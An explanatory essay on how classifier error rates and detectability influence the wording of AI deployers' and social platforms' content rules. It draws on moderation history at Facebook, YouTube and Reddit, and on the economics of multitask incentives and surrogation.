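# How the Limits of Classifiers Shape the Rules Organizations Write for AI

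## How a classifier can influence a written rule

An organization that puts an AI system to use, such as a bank with a customer chatbot, is a deployer, whether or not it built the underlying model. Deployers usually write down what the system may say and do and how people may use it, in a document called a behavioral policy. A large deployer cannot read every conversation, so it enforces many of its rules with classifiers, which are programs that assign content to a category, usually "breaks the rule" or "does not". Deployers may write the rules they think right and then look for ways to enforce them, or they may write the rules their classifiers can enforce. Social media companies have faced the same problem for about two decades and have published far more about it than AI deployers have, so much of the evidence comes from them.

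### What a classifier does

Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), an overview by the British communications regulator, describes how a classifier is usually trained and used. People label examples as violating or not, and training adjusts the program until it makes similar decisions about new content. The program then gives each new item a confidence score. Some services automatically remove items with very high scores and send less certain cases to a human moderator. In an AI product, the classifier is often part of a guardrail, a check that can block, change or flag the system's inputs or outputs.

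A threshold is the score at which a classifier's output triggers an action. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from Google's machine learning course, gives the example of two emails that a spam filter scores at 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. Raising the threshold generally reduces false alarms but lets more spam through. To reduce both kinds of error at once, an organization needs a better classifier or an easier classification task.

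Three measures describe the errors, and Google defines each as a simple fraction:

- Recall is the share of real violations that the classifier flags: violations flagged ÷ all violations.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations: violations flagged ÷ everything flagged.
- The false positive rate is the share of permitted items that the classifier wrongly flags: permitted items flagged ÷ all permitted items.

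Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is misleading when violations are rare. If 1% of items break a rule, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate even though it catches no violations. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, warns that a platform could call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean any of several measurements.

Classifiers also differ in whose rules they apply. A fixed-category classifier comes with a set list of harms, and changing the list requires new training data. A custom classifier applies one organization's own rules. Customizing has been expensive. Ofcom notes that building classifiers takes specialist talent and abundant data, and that a smaller service that buys a tool from a vendor may still need resources to fit it to its own policies. Such a service may find it easiest to adopt the vendor's list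 as its policy. Some newer custom classifiers are policy-reading, meaning they take the written policy as an input each time they judge an item.

### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish two ways of writing a prohibition. A rule names facts that anyone can observe, such as driving over 65 miles per hour. A standard names a value that someone has to judge, such as driving too fast. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule prohibits before people act, whereas what a standard prohibits is decided only afterwards. Rules are easier to apply but fit their purpose less closely. For example, a limit of 65 penalizes a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty road, but not a reckless driver doing 60 in fog.

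An organization can train a classifier without a written rule by having people label examples of "harmful advice" using their own judgment. But if the labelers disagree about what is harmful, their labels will be inconsistent, and the classifier will have no clear line to learn. The organization therefore has a reason to replace a broad standard with a specific rule even before it measures the classifier's error rate.

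### An invented example

In an invented example, a bank's chatbot sends 1,000,000 messages, and 1,000 of them break the bank's rule against harmful financial advice. The bank's classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, so it flags 900 of the harmful messages and 9,990 of the 999,000 permitted ones. Its precision is 900 ÷ 10,890, or about 8%, which means about eleven of every twelve flags are mistakes. Precision is this low because violations are rare, so even a small fraction of the permitted messages outnumbers the harmful ones.

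A social network can leave a doubtful post up, or show it to fewer people, while a moderator reviews it. A bank doesn't have time for that review because its customer is waiting for an answer, so it would have to either block thousands of good replies or let the flagged replies through.

Now suppose that 400 of the harmful messages tell a customer to buy a particular stock, and no harmless message does. The bank rewrites its policy to forbid only messages that do this. These cases are easy to recognize, and the classifier reaches 95% recall with a false positive rate of 0.02%.

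| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that break the rule | 1,000 | 400 |
| Violations flagged | 900 | 380 |
| Violations missed | 100 | 20 |
| Permitted messages flagged | 9,990 | about 200 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 66% |

The bank has improved on every measure in the table, and part of the improvement is real, since about 9,800 fewer permitted messages set off a false alarm. But the new rule also permits the other 600 messages, which might coax an indebted customer into another loan, though the messages themselves have not changed. If all 200 remaining false alarms fall on harmless messages, 620 messages that broke the original rule now get past the classifier, up from 100, while the bank's own count of missed violations has fallen from 100 to 20.

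The assumed rarity is realistic. In a 2022 post on how it develops its policies, YouTube reported that 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views from July to September that year were of violating content. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives rates on Facebook ranging from 0.07% of views for adult nudity to 0.21% for violent and graphic content. Both companies count what people still see after enforcement, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much violating material people post.

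Meta also reports precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, far above either figure in the example. Meta presents these figures as a measure of over-enforcement, so they describe the actions it took rather than every item its classifiers flagged. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced in a quarter. In the bank's case, 0.1% of all messages would be 1,000, as many as the harmful ones, so an error rate this low can occur with mediocre precision.

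Changing a rule's text can also change a published violation rate. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube estimates its rate by sampling views and sending the videos to human reviewers. The reviewers apply the current guidelines. When YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, the rate rose slightly, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. The NZ Herald observed that the reported rate may fall if YouTube judges fewer videos to be violations.

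### Three kinds of influence

The bank narrowed a rule to fit its classifier. An organization can also leave a rule unwritten because nobody can say how they would detect a breach. This is harder to study, since there is no earlier text to compare. And weak detection can make a policy stricter: the organization keeps a broad ban, and a permission waits until a detector is good enough to separate the harmless cases from the harmful ones. Ofcom gives the example of a service that bans all nudity, including the consensual and non-pornographic kind, so that harmful kinds are less likely to slip through undetected. (It adds that the same service might do so to reassure advertisers.)

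All three differ from a rule that an organization writes but does not enforce. If the bank had kept the broad rule and raised the threshold until the classifier flagged the same 580 messages as under the narrow rule, customers would have received the same messages. But the 620 harmful messages that got through would all still be violations, whereas the narrow rule allows 600 of them. A customer could rightly complain about a violation, an auditor could count the violations, and the bank would have a reason to buy a better classifier.

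Such gaps between a rule's text and its enforcement are common. Meta concedes on the bullying page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* that bullying is harder for technology to find than other violations because it is so personal, but the company keeps the rule and relies partly on people to report breaches. In January 2025 Meta deliberately widened the gap. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that filters would focus on illegal and severe violations, that Meta would wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones, and that the filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing anything (quoted in Kayyali). Meta also relaxed the text of some policies at the same time, including those on hate speech, so the announcement covered changes to both the rules and their enforcement.

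The results were what one would expect from a higher threshold. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta said it had halved its mistakes, while the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the rise partly to its effort to reduce mistakes and partly to people sharing more such material, so the higher threshold does not explain the whole increase.

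### Telling influence from coincidence

A detector influenced a written rule if the organization would have worded the rule differently with a better detector. "Detector" here means anything an organization uses to find violations, including keyword filters, lists of known files and human reviewers. The bank's classifier influenced its rule if the bank would have kept the broad wording, instead of narrowing it, given a more precise classifier. If the bank would have narrowed the rule anyway, perhaps because its lawyers objected to the word "harmful", then the classifier did not influence it.

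Nobody can rerun the drafting to test whether a classifier influenced a rule, and a match between an organization's rules and what its detectors find proves little, because companies also train detectors to fit rules. YouTube describes a process that mostly runs from rule to classifier. Staff watch dozens or even hundreds of videos and compare several places to draw the line. Experienced moderators try out the draft guidelines, followed by hundreds of others, and staff revise the guidelines until the larger group also applies them accurately, which can take months. The findings help train the models, and the policy launches after a testing period. This process should produce a close fit between rule and classifier.

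Detection still influences how a rule is written. Thousands of moderators must be able to enforce a draft consistently, and YouTube wants both people and machines to reach high accuracy before launch. Most of the rewording YouTube describes addresses the limits of human reviewers, who count as detectors under the test but are not classifiers. It is unclear from YouTube's account how much the models affect the wording.

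A rule and a detector can also match because something else produced both. The law forbids sexual images of children, so companies ban them and have also invested in tools that recognize known copies. The rule closely fits what the tools can detect, but it exists because of the law. Stronger evidence that a detector influenced a rule would be a change in the rule's text soon after the detector improved, or an explanation from the drafters of why they dropped a clause.

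Several other explanations compete with detection:

- Law. Services generally aim to ban whatever is illegal, as Ofcom notes. But law can also work without touching a company's rules. In the second half of 2025 Meta made more than 27 million restrictions under local law, on content that did not break its own standards.
- Cost. Moderators and classifiers are expensive. This explanation is hard to hold apart from detection, because an imprecise classifier costs money chiefly through the people who must check its flags.
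- Reputation. YouTube is frank that advertisers do not want to appear beside harmful content and that its long-term success as a business depends on the rules.
- Values. Kettemann and Schulz, in *Setting Rules for 2,7 Billion*, a study for which one researcher sat in on Facebook's policy meetings for a week in 2019, set out the company's stated aim of giving people "voice", within limits that protect authenticity, safety, privacy and dignity. Stated values are fairly weak evidence about wording, since a company can sincerely cite dignity for a rule whose exact terms came out of testing.
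- Oversight. By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 recommendations from its Oversight Board, a body that reviews its moderation decisions, and had committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it could.

These causes can combine. For example, a law may require a company to have a rule on a subject, while the available detectors determine how the company words it. The counterfactual test then gives different results for the rule's existence and its wording.

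There are four competing views of how classifiers influence written rules. The first is that detection determines the rules, because organizations facing more content than they can judge come to forbid what their reviewers and programs can recognize, and because measurability bias, the tendency to neglect what one cannot measure, pushes them the same way. The second is that law, money and values determine what the rules forbid, and companies then find detectors to fit. Defenders of enforceable rules hold the third view, which accepts that detection shapes the text and considers this good, because people are treated arbitrarily when nobody can apply a rule consistently. The newest view is that the limit came from older technology, and that classifiers that read an organization's own policy remove it.

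## The view that detection sets the rules: the history of content moderation

The best evidence that detection sets the rules comes from the years when Facebook and YouTube first wrote detailed rules. Both companies began with short, loose instructions. As posts multiplied, staff could not apply them consistently, so the companies replaced them with rules that named things a reviewer could see. According to this view, the change was almost inevitable. A company may want to ban cruelty, but its reviewers can delete only what they recognize in a few seconds. The ban therefore becomes one on particular words, images or combinations of facts, and the company permits every other kind of cruelty.

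Much of what outsiders know about this period comes from *The New Governors* (2018), a law review article in which Klonick reports interviews with former employees and moderators.

### From gut feeling to a rulebook

Charlotte Willner, who worked in customer service and moderation at Facebook before the end of 2008, recalled that most of her training came down to "Feel bad? Take it down". The written guidance was about a page long and listed things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people, without giving reasons. Dave Willner, who in 2009 joined a small team specializing in moderation, did not object to the listed items, but he saw a problem with broader instructions. Early drafts told reviewers to take down anything mean, racist or bullying, and he concluded that forty college students told to delete racist speech would not agree on what was racist.

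Willner set out to remove every term that called for a value judgment or a feeling. His first draft, in 2009, ran to about 15,000 words and was meant to produce the same decision on a post no matter who reviewed it. He described the work as technical writing. Reviewers cannot follow an instruction to delete photos of "ugly clothes", he told Klonick, but they can delete photos of "orange hats". Such a rule would also remove photos of attractive orange hats and miss ugly hats of other colors. Art was similarly hard to define. Willner said there are "no art pixels" in a picture, so the team stopped trying to define art and asked only when a picture that already counted as nude, racist or violent deserved an exception.

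These internal rules came before the public ones. Jud Hoffman, who joined as global policy manager around this time, worked with Willner to turn the drafts into operating rules for moderators, and the Community Standards that Facebook then published drew partly on those rules. Gillespie (2018), in *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable*, describes how policy teams also translate existing public guidelines into instructions suited to rapid, piecemeal review, and argues that much is lost and much is added in the process.

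YouTube's moderation developed in a similar way. In mid-2006, sixty people reviewed all the videos that users flagged. Ten of them handled breaches of the terms of service, using a one-page list of things to remove, such as animal abuse, blood, visible nudity and pornography. A few months later the list had become a six-page booklet, which lawyers and policy executives helped to write. Between May 2009 and May 2011, uploads rose from 20 to 48 hours of video per minute, and YouTube enlarged its moderation team and outsourced much of the work. Precise rules, many of them exceptions to other rules, slowly replaced individual judgments about gratuitous violence.

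Klonick classes the early lists as standards. That description fits "Feel bad? Take it down" better than it fits YouTube's page, since anyone can see blood or a naked body. Over time YouTube mostly added distinctions to its rules, and some of them made the rules harder to apply. In 2007 Nicole Wong, a company lawyer, took down an untitled video of a man being beaten. The man turned out to be an Egyptian protester, so YouTube put the video back and wrote another exception to its rule against violence. A reviewer could not tell from the footage alone that it documented a human rights abuse.

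Platforms had to put exceptions in writing because of the volume of posts they handled. Del Harvey, then in charge of trust and safety at Twitter, said in 2014 that a one-in-a-million event happened there 500 times a day. A newspaper editor can treat a strange photograph as a special case, but a platform's reviewers see hundreds like it and need to know what to do with all of them.

### Threats and bullying

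Facebook's rule on threats relied on facts a reviewer could find in the post instead of context. A threat is dangerous if the speaker means it and can carry it out, but a reviewer usually cannot tell either from a few lines of text. Hoffman's team therefore listed four details to look for: a time, a place, a method and a target. If a post specified any three, reviewers removed it, and Facebook notified the authorities where appropriate. The posts in this table are invented.

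| Post | Time | Place | Method | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to stab Sam at the gym tomorrow" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| "Tomorrow I stab Sam" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| "Sam, eat my lunch tomorrow and I'll strangle you at your desk" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| "Sam will get what's coming to him" | No | No | No | Yes | Stays up |

Each detail is either present or absent, which makes sixteen combinations, and five of them lead to removal. Two reviewers in different countries should usually count the same number of details. But that number measures how specific a threat is, which is only loosely related to how credible it is. So reviewers remove the joke about lunch and leave the vague warning up, even if the person who wrote the warning has attacked Sam before.

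Real instructions have produced results of this kind. Gillespie (2018), in *Custodians of the Internet*, examines documents for Facebook's reviewers that the Guardian published in 2017. Facebook's public standards ruled out threats of sexual violence, yet the documents marked as acceptable a post explaining how to snap a woman's neck. That post gives a method but no time, place or particular victim, so it would have survived Hoffman's test as well. (The documents date from years after the test and may have relied on other criteria.)

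Hoffman told Klonick that the traditional definition of bullying involves a difference in social power between two people and a history of contact, but a reviewer who opened a report could see neither. Reviewers may have only seconds for each item, as Gillespie explains, and platforms usually remove the surrounding conversation and the poster's identity, partly for privacy. Facebook could assume that the power difference and history existed and delete a lot of teasing between friends, or assume that they did not and leave victims without help.

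Facebook chose to rely on complaints about bullying. If a private individual told Facebook that a post was about them and that they did not like it, Facebook removed the post. Reviewers no longer had to decide whether anyone had been bullied.

Klonick's account comes closest here to showing that a better detector would have changed a rule's wording. A person responsible for the rule stated the usual definition, explained why reviewers could not apply it and described what Facebook used instead. If reviewers had been able to see the relationship, Facebook would presumably have kept power and history in the rule. Hoffman was not especially proud of the substitute. He was sure people were using it to game the system, and he did not know whether the company had made the right decision.

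A policy may also lack an exception because the exception would be hard to enforce. In 2016, as Gillespie recounts, Facebook repeatedly deleted Nick Ut's photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, including when the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten and then Norway's prime minister posted it. Trainers had been using the photograph to teach reviewers what to remove, despite its historical significance. Justin Osofsky, a Facebook vice president, said that in many cases no clear line separates nude or violent images that are historically important from those that are not, and that screening millions of posts case by case is hard. Facebook still restored the picture after more than a week of bad press. Reviewers had not become better at recognizing historical importance, so the change must have come from outside the moderation system.

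### Matching known files

People applied all the rules described so far. Software first became reliable at a narrower job, finding new copies of files that someone had already judged.

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft introduced in 2009, converts an image to grayscale, lays a grid over it and assigns a number to each square. The resulting hash works like a fingerprint. A platform compares the hash of every uploaded image with the hashes of known images of child sexual abuse, of which there were about 720,000 when Klonick wrote, and can block a match before anyone sees it. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach explain in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020) that a cryptographic hash, the kind used to check that nobody has tampered with a file, changes completely when one pixel changes. Platforms need to match slightly edited copies too, so they prefer hashes that stay similar when the images do.

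In matching, a person has already interpreted the catalogued images, so the software does not have to. For the same reason, PhotoDNA cannot identify an abusive image that nobody has catalogued. PhotoDNA also offers little support for the view that detection sets the rules, since the ban on these images comes from the law.

YouTube's Content ID is a better example of detection setting the rules. Copyright holders supply their recordings, YouTube compares new uploads with them, and the holder of a matching work can have the video taken down or collect part of its advertising revenue. Copyright law allows some unlicensed copying, such as for parody or teaching, but a match shows only that copying took place, so the uploader has to argue that it was allowed. Research cited by Gorwa and colleagues found that even a clear case can take months and require legal help.

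YouTube created its own procedure, separate from the legal process for requesting removal, in which a match gives the copyright holder a choice of remedies. It could not have run this procedure without the fingerprints. Pressure from media companies, including Viacom, which sued YouTube for massive infringement, gave it the motive to make a rule, and the detector influenced the form the rule took.

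A shared database of terrorist material is harder to reconcile with the view that detection sets the rules. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft created it, and thirteen companies were using it by the time Gorwa and colleagues wrote. After a gunman broadcast his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook added hashes of about 800 versions of the video to the database. The company counted at least 1.5 million uploads in the first 24 hours and said that it had blocked some 1.2 million of them automatically. Companies in the scheme can use the same hashes, yet each applies its own definition of terrorist content when deciding what to do with a match. If detection were enough to set the rules, sharing a detector should have made those definitions more alike. It is unclear, however, to what extent the companies act on hashes that others have contributed.

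Hash matching can still change what a rule means in practice. According to the leaked Facebook documents, reviewers had to judge extremist images by whether the poster celebrated or condemned what they showed. A hash contains no information about the poster's attitude. Gillespie warns that a video identified as propaganda in one setting will produce the same match when a journalist or historian posts it.

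### Reddit's AutoModerator

Reddit is a useful place to look for rules that change to suit a tool, because it has more than 100,000 active communities, called subreddits, whose volunteer moderators write their own rules. Many of them use AutoModerator, or AutoMod, a program that acts on patterns moderators specify, such as a list of forbidden words. Chad Birch wrote it to help moderate a gaming subreddit, and Reddit adopted it across the site in 2015. If detection sets the rules, communities that depend on AutoMod should adopt more rules about words, links and other things it can check.

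The fullest study of the tool, *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), does not report such a drift among its main findings. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others, some from subreddits with millions of subscribers, such as r/politics and r/space. They found that moderators relied heavily on AutoMod and needed audit tools to help tune it, a place to share tools, and a better division of labor between people and software. These findings concern how moderators run AutoMod and leave open whether they had reworded any rules to suit the software.

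In the examples reported in the press, moderators worked around AutoMod's limits without giving up the rule. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) describes how a filter for obscene words would also catch a serious discussion of Donald Trump's remark about grabbing women. Users would then have to ask a moderator to restore the post. Robert Peck, who moderated two large picture subreddits, could not use AutoMod to examine the pictures, so he had it check their titles and look for the parentheses that spam accounts often used.

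Peck's method uses one text as the rule for users and another as the set of patterns for the program, so moderators can adjust the patterns without changing the rule. *ModSandbox* (2022), which drew on surveys and on interviews with five moderators, describes them updating their automated rules only after mistakes appeared, and proposes a way to predict the mistakes beforehand. Moderators also handle many of the errors themselves. According to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), they often have to review what AutoMod removes or flags and deal with the complaints. The rule also shapes the tool in *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024), which describes moderators configuring bots to enforce their community's rules as participation grows.

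Some rules combine a vague standard with a restriction that a program can check. Under an r/Minecraft rule quoted in *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026), users must "Keep self-promotion to a minimum" and moderators have discretion over removal. The moderators kept this standard and added a restriction on links to outside content for new users. They may well have added it because a program can easily check for a link and the age of an account, though the reason they give is to encourage participation.

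Subreddits also adopt rules they cannot reliably enforce. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, found communities restricting AI-generated content although no foolproof detector existed. According to the design company ZURB, one moderator complained that Rules Hub, a newer Reddit tool for moderators, could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules.

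The way researchers study moderation may explain why nobody has documented the drift. Wright (2022), in *Automated Platform Governance Through Visibility and Scale*, points out that much research treats moderation as a series of decisions and evaluates algorithms by their accuracy. A researcher measuring accuracy has to hold the rule fixed, and so cannot observe it changing. Wright's criticism is a reason to look for rules that moderators rewrote to suit AutoMod, but it does not provide an example. A direct test would compare archived copies of subreddit rules from before and after moderators began using the program.

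### What automation might do to policy

Gillespie makes the most direct argument that machine detection can change a written rule. A classifier works only with what a platform can represent as data, so its designers need a measurable proxy for what they want to find. Early software for finding pornography looked for large, continuous areas of skin-colored pixels. Portraits, babies and beach photos could cause errors, and sunsets were a persistent problem. Later versions improved, but they still detected nudity, which is an imperfect proxy because some pornography contains none and much nudity is not pornographic. Gillespie worries that "commitments to the proxy can pull on the rule itself". A platform that can reliably find naked bodies may extend a ban on sexually explicit images to all nudity so that its policy matches its software.

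The mechanism is plausible, and Ofcom gives a similar example of a service that bans all nudity. But Gillespie says only that a platform "may" do this and does not name one that did.

Gillespie's real example is Twitter. Its engineers noticed that much of the harassment people reported looked like spam, with new accounts sending rapid, repeated messages and getting no reply. Twitter concentrated on that pattern because it could detect it, which Gillespie thinks may have given the company false assurance while other kinds of harassment continued. The example shows a detector directing a company's attention, but it is weak evidence that detectors shape written rules, because Twitter's rules were growing broader. Klonick recounts that in 2015, after heavy public criticism, the company prohibited indirect threats, nonconsensual nude images, and promoting violence against people because of characteristics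 such as race or religion. These rules covered conduct that a search for spam-like behavior would miss, such as a single indirect threat from an established account.

Gillespie also argues that automation makes existing judgments harder to change. Developers consider a classifier successful when it draws the same distinctions as the people who labeled its examples, so it tends to repeat their assumptions and handle new slang or new forms of abuse poorly. A company that wanted to change a rule would have to relabel its examples and retrain the classifier, which gives it a reason to keep the rule even when it ought to change.

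Gorwa and colleagues share this concern about rules that become fixed, but their argument is mainly about who can see and challenge them. They expect automation to make three existing problems worse:

- Opacity. Users often cannot tell whether software played a part in a removal, and outside researchers cannot inspect the databases of forbidden material.
- Unfairness. Any classifier for "toxic" speech has to favor some definition of offense over others, and the choice affects some groups more than others. Users who tried out Perspective, a Google tool for scoring comments, found that it rated the single word "Arabs" 63% toxic and "I love führer" 3%.
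- Depoliticization. When a filter works smoothly, people stop arguing about the rule behind it. Few people now ask who decides what counts as spam. Facebook could report that it proactively removed 99.6% of terrorist propaganda, but its removal figures covered only ISIS and al-Qaeda, and the percentage passes over the question of who is a terrorist.

All three problems can arise even if a company never rewrites a rule to suit its software. A platform could write its policy on entirely moral grounds, automate it faithfully and still have them. Gorwa and colleagues add that a better matching algorithm does not resolve concerns about how Facebook creates its standards. Their case against automation is therefore compatible with the rival view that law, money and values decide what the rules forbid.

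### Reviewers came before classifiers

Klonick gives three causes for the move from standards to rules: the number of users and amount of content grew rapidly, the user base spread around the world, and Facebook relied more on human moderators from diverse backgrounds. She does not list classifiers because the rules came before software did much of the detection. Willner drafted his rulebook in 2009, but Facebook's software did not report more offensive photos than its users did until about 2016, according to a TechCrunch report that Gillespie cites. Even then, people made the decisions about the photos the software reported. The history therefore supports the claim that enforceability shaped the rules, although people rather than classifiers were doing the detection at the time.

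Changes in Facebook's user base also affected its rules. When most users were American college students, staff could rely on a roughly shared idea of what was offensive, but they couldn't once Facebook had users around the world. Even a perfect detector of racist speech would have needed someone to define racism, so Facebook would probably have had to write more explicit rules however good its reviewers were.

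The spread of automation alongside uniform rules does not prove that one caused the other. Hasinoff and Schneider (2022), in *From Scalability to Subsidiarity in Addressing Online Harm*, argue that large platforms automate moderation wherever they can, and typically apply one set of rules to everybody, because they want to grow without changing their basic form. A company with this ambition would want uniform rules even if all its reviewers were people.

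The lesson from reviewers extends to classifiers only if the same rules are hard for both to apply. To some extent they are. For example, neither can learn the history between two people from a single post. Classifiers also learn reviewers' rules when a platform trains them on its moderators' past decisions. If the moderators counted times, places, methods and targets, the classifier will learn to approximate that count.

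The two differ in other respects. Willner's problem was that forty people would give different answers about the same post. A classifier with fixed settings normally gives the same post the same score each time, so a company that used one would face the disagreement earlier, among the people labeling its training examples. A person with a checklist could apply the threat test, but simple word filters could not have, because they match words without regard to meaning, and recognizing "after practice" as a time requires understanding the sentence.

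The bullying rule is the clearest example of a rule that suits people but not software, because it depends on whether the target objects, which a program scanning posts cannot observe. If Facebook had been writing for a classifier in 2009, it might have chosen a list of insults. A bank that checks its chatbot's replies before customers see them cannot use a rule that depends on a complaint, because no customer has read the message yet.

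## Why measurable aims crowd out others

Twitter's engineers concentrated on harassment that looked like spam because they could detect it, while other harassment continued. Economists have a model of why people neglect work that nobody can measure. But the model is about effort, and a company can neglect a rule without deleting it. Anyone arguing that detection sets the rules must therefore also show that what people work on affects which rules they write.

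### One worker, two tasks

Older theories of incentive pay usually treated a job as a single task, so a stronger reward led to more work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered workers with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

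In the simplest version, a worker puts effort t₁ into a measured task and t₂ into an unmeasured one. The employer sees only an imperfect measure of t₁ and pays a fixed salary plus a bonus, a₁, for each measured unit. The worker adds effort to the measured task until the bonus for a little more no longer outweighs the added fatigue or lost time. The other task earns no bonus, but Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point, so the worker still does some of it.

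Raising the bonus draws effort into the measured task. Each extra unit there displaces this much effort from the unmeasured task:

C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂

C₁₂ is the amount by which work on one task raises the cost of doing more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it. The best bonus takes this displacement into account:

a₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + r × σ₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

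B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The top line is the gain from more measured work minus the loss from the unmeasured work it displaces. The bottom line reduces the bonus when the measure is noisy (σ₁²) and the worker dislikes unpredictable pay (r). C₁₁ is how quickly the measured task becomes more tiring.

Suppose the invented bank employs an engineer to improve its classifier. She works on finding messages that recommend a stock, which the bank can count, and messages that coax indebted customers into another loan, which it cannot. A day of stock work is worth $300 to the bank, and a day of loan work is worth $600. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 100 and C₁₂ is 50, so each extra day on stocks displaces half a day on loans. The count is accurate, so the denominator is 1.

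| Bonus per day of stock work | Days on stocks per month | Days on loans per month | Value to the bank | Cost to her of the extra effort | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 6 | 6 | $5,400 | $0 | $5,400 |
| $150 | 8 | 5 | $5,400 | $150 | $5,250 |
| $300 | 10 | 4 | $5,400 | $600 | $4,800 |

Each extra day the engineer spends on stocks gains the bank $300 but takes away half a day of loan work, which is worth $600 a day. The gain and loss cancel, so a bonus for stock work makes the engineer work harder without benefiting the bank. The best bonus is therefore 300 − 600 × ½ = 0. If a day of loan work were worth only $200, the best bonus would be $200. If it were worth more than $600, the bank would do best to penalize stock work, even though that work is useful.

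The result changes if work on one task makes the other easier. When work on stock messages produces tools that also make loan messages easier to find, C₁₂ is negative, and a bonus for the measured task increases effort on both tasks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker who can shift attention freely between a measured task and an unmeasured one, when the employer gets nothing of value unless the worker does some of the unmeasured task. Any bonus then draws all the worker's attention to the measured task, so a fixed wage is best. They use this case to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and such a clause would be easy to write. A homeowner who paid for speed might get careless work. Commercial builders' contracts often include the clause, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to commercial buyers' ability to specify and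 check quality.

Some business practices fit the model. Fast-food franchisees pay at most 10% of sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee owns the business and has a reason to protect its long-term value, which a manager chasing a sales bonus might neglect. But here Holmstrom and Milgrom were explaining patterns others had already found. Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka tested the model in Chinese factories. More than twenty years after Holmstrom and Milgrom's work, they still described the theory as decades ahead of the evidence, in an abstract reproduced in Organizations and Markets' *Field Experiment in Multitasking* (2013).

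### Corrupted measures and mistaken goals

The bank's count of stock messages stays accurate however the engineer spends her time. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, describes how measures stop being accurate. The more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Her cheating made the scores inaccurate, whereas drilling basic skills would have neglected other subjects but left the scores a valid measure of those skills.

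Surrogation occurs when people lose sight of what a measure was meant to represent and treat the measure as the goal itself. A principal might come to believe, for example, that a good education is a high test score. Neither the multitask model nor Campbell's law requires this confusion. The Greenville teacher, for instance, presumably knew that her students had not learned more geography.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in translation*, ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation, the use of measures as substitutes for the strategy behind them. Managers tended to surrogate, but did so less when their pay depended on several measures of the same strategic aim. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that surrogation also fell when managers had helped select the strategy.

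If the later result holds in companies that write rules, the people who draft a policy should be less prone to surrogation than engineers who receive a finished policy and a target, because the drafters help choose its aims. The confusion would then affect how the policy is enforced more than how it is worded. The studies were of business strategy, however, and policy drafters may behave differently.

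### Facebook's proactive rate

In April 2018, Zuckerberg accepted the criticism that Facebook enforced its nudity rules better than its hate speech rules as fair. VentureBeat reported that he told analysts it was "much easier to make an AI system that can detect a nipple" than to determine what is hate speech. Facebook published its first enforcement figures the next month. *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time* (Rosen, 2018) reports that, of the content Facebook removed in the first quarter of 2018, its technology flagged 96% of the nudity and sexual content before any user reported it, but only 38% of the hate speech.

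The second figure then rose fast. Mike Schroepfer, the company's chief technology officer, gave rates for hate speech of 24% in late 2017, 80.5% in late 2019 and 97% in the last quarter of 2020 (Schroepfer (2021), in *Update on Our Progress on AI and Hate Speech Detection*). The rate was still above 97% in October 2021. The rate for nudity, already 96%, had little room to rise.

Facebook calls this figure the proactive rate, and Meta's *Proactive rate* defines it as:

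content found and acted on before a user reported it ÷ all content acted on

The formula differs from recall, which divides by all violations, including those nobody found. Suppose people post 10,000 hateful messages. Facebook's systems find 388, users report another 12, and the company removes all 400. The proactive rate is 388 ÷ 400, or 97%. But 9,600 hateful messages stay up, and recall is only 4%. If users stopped reporting, the proactive rate would rise to 100%, even though Facebook would remove fewer messages.

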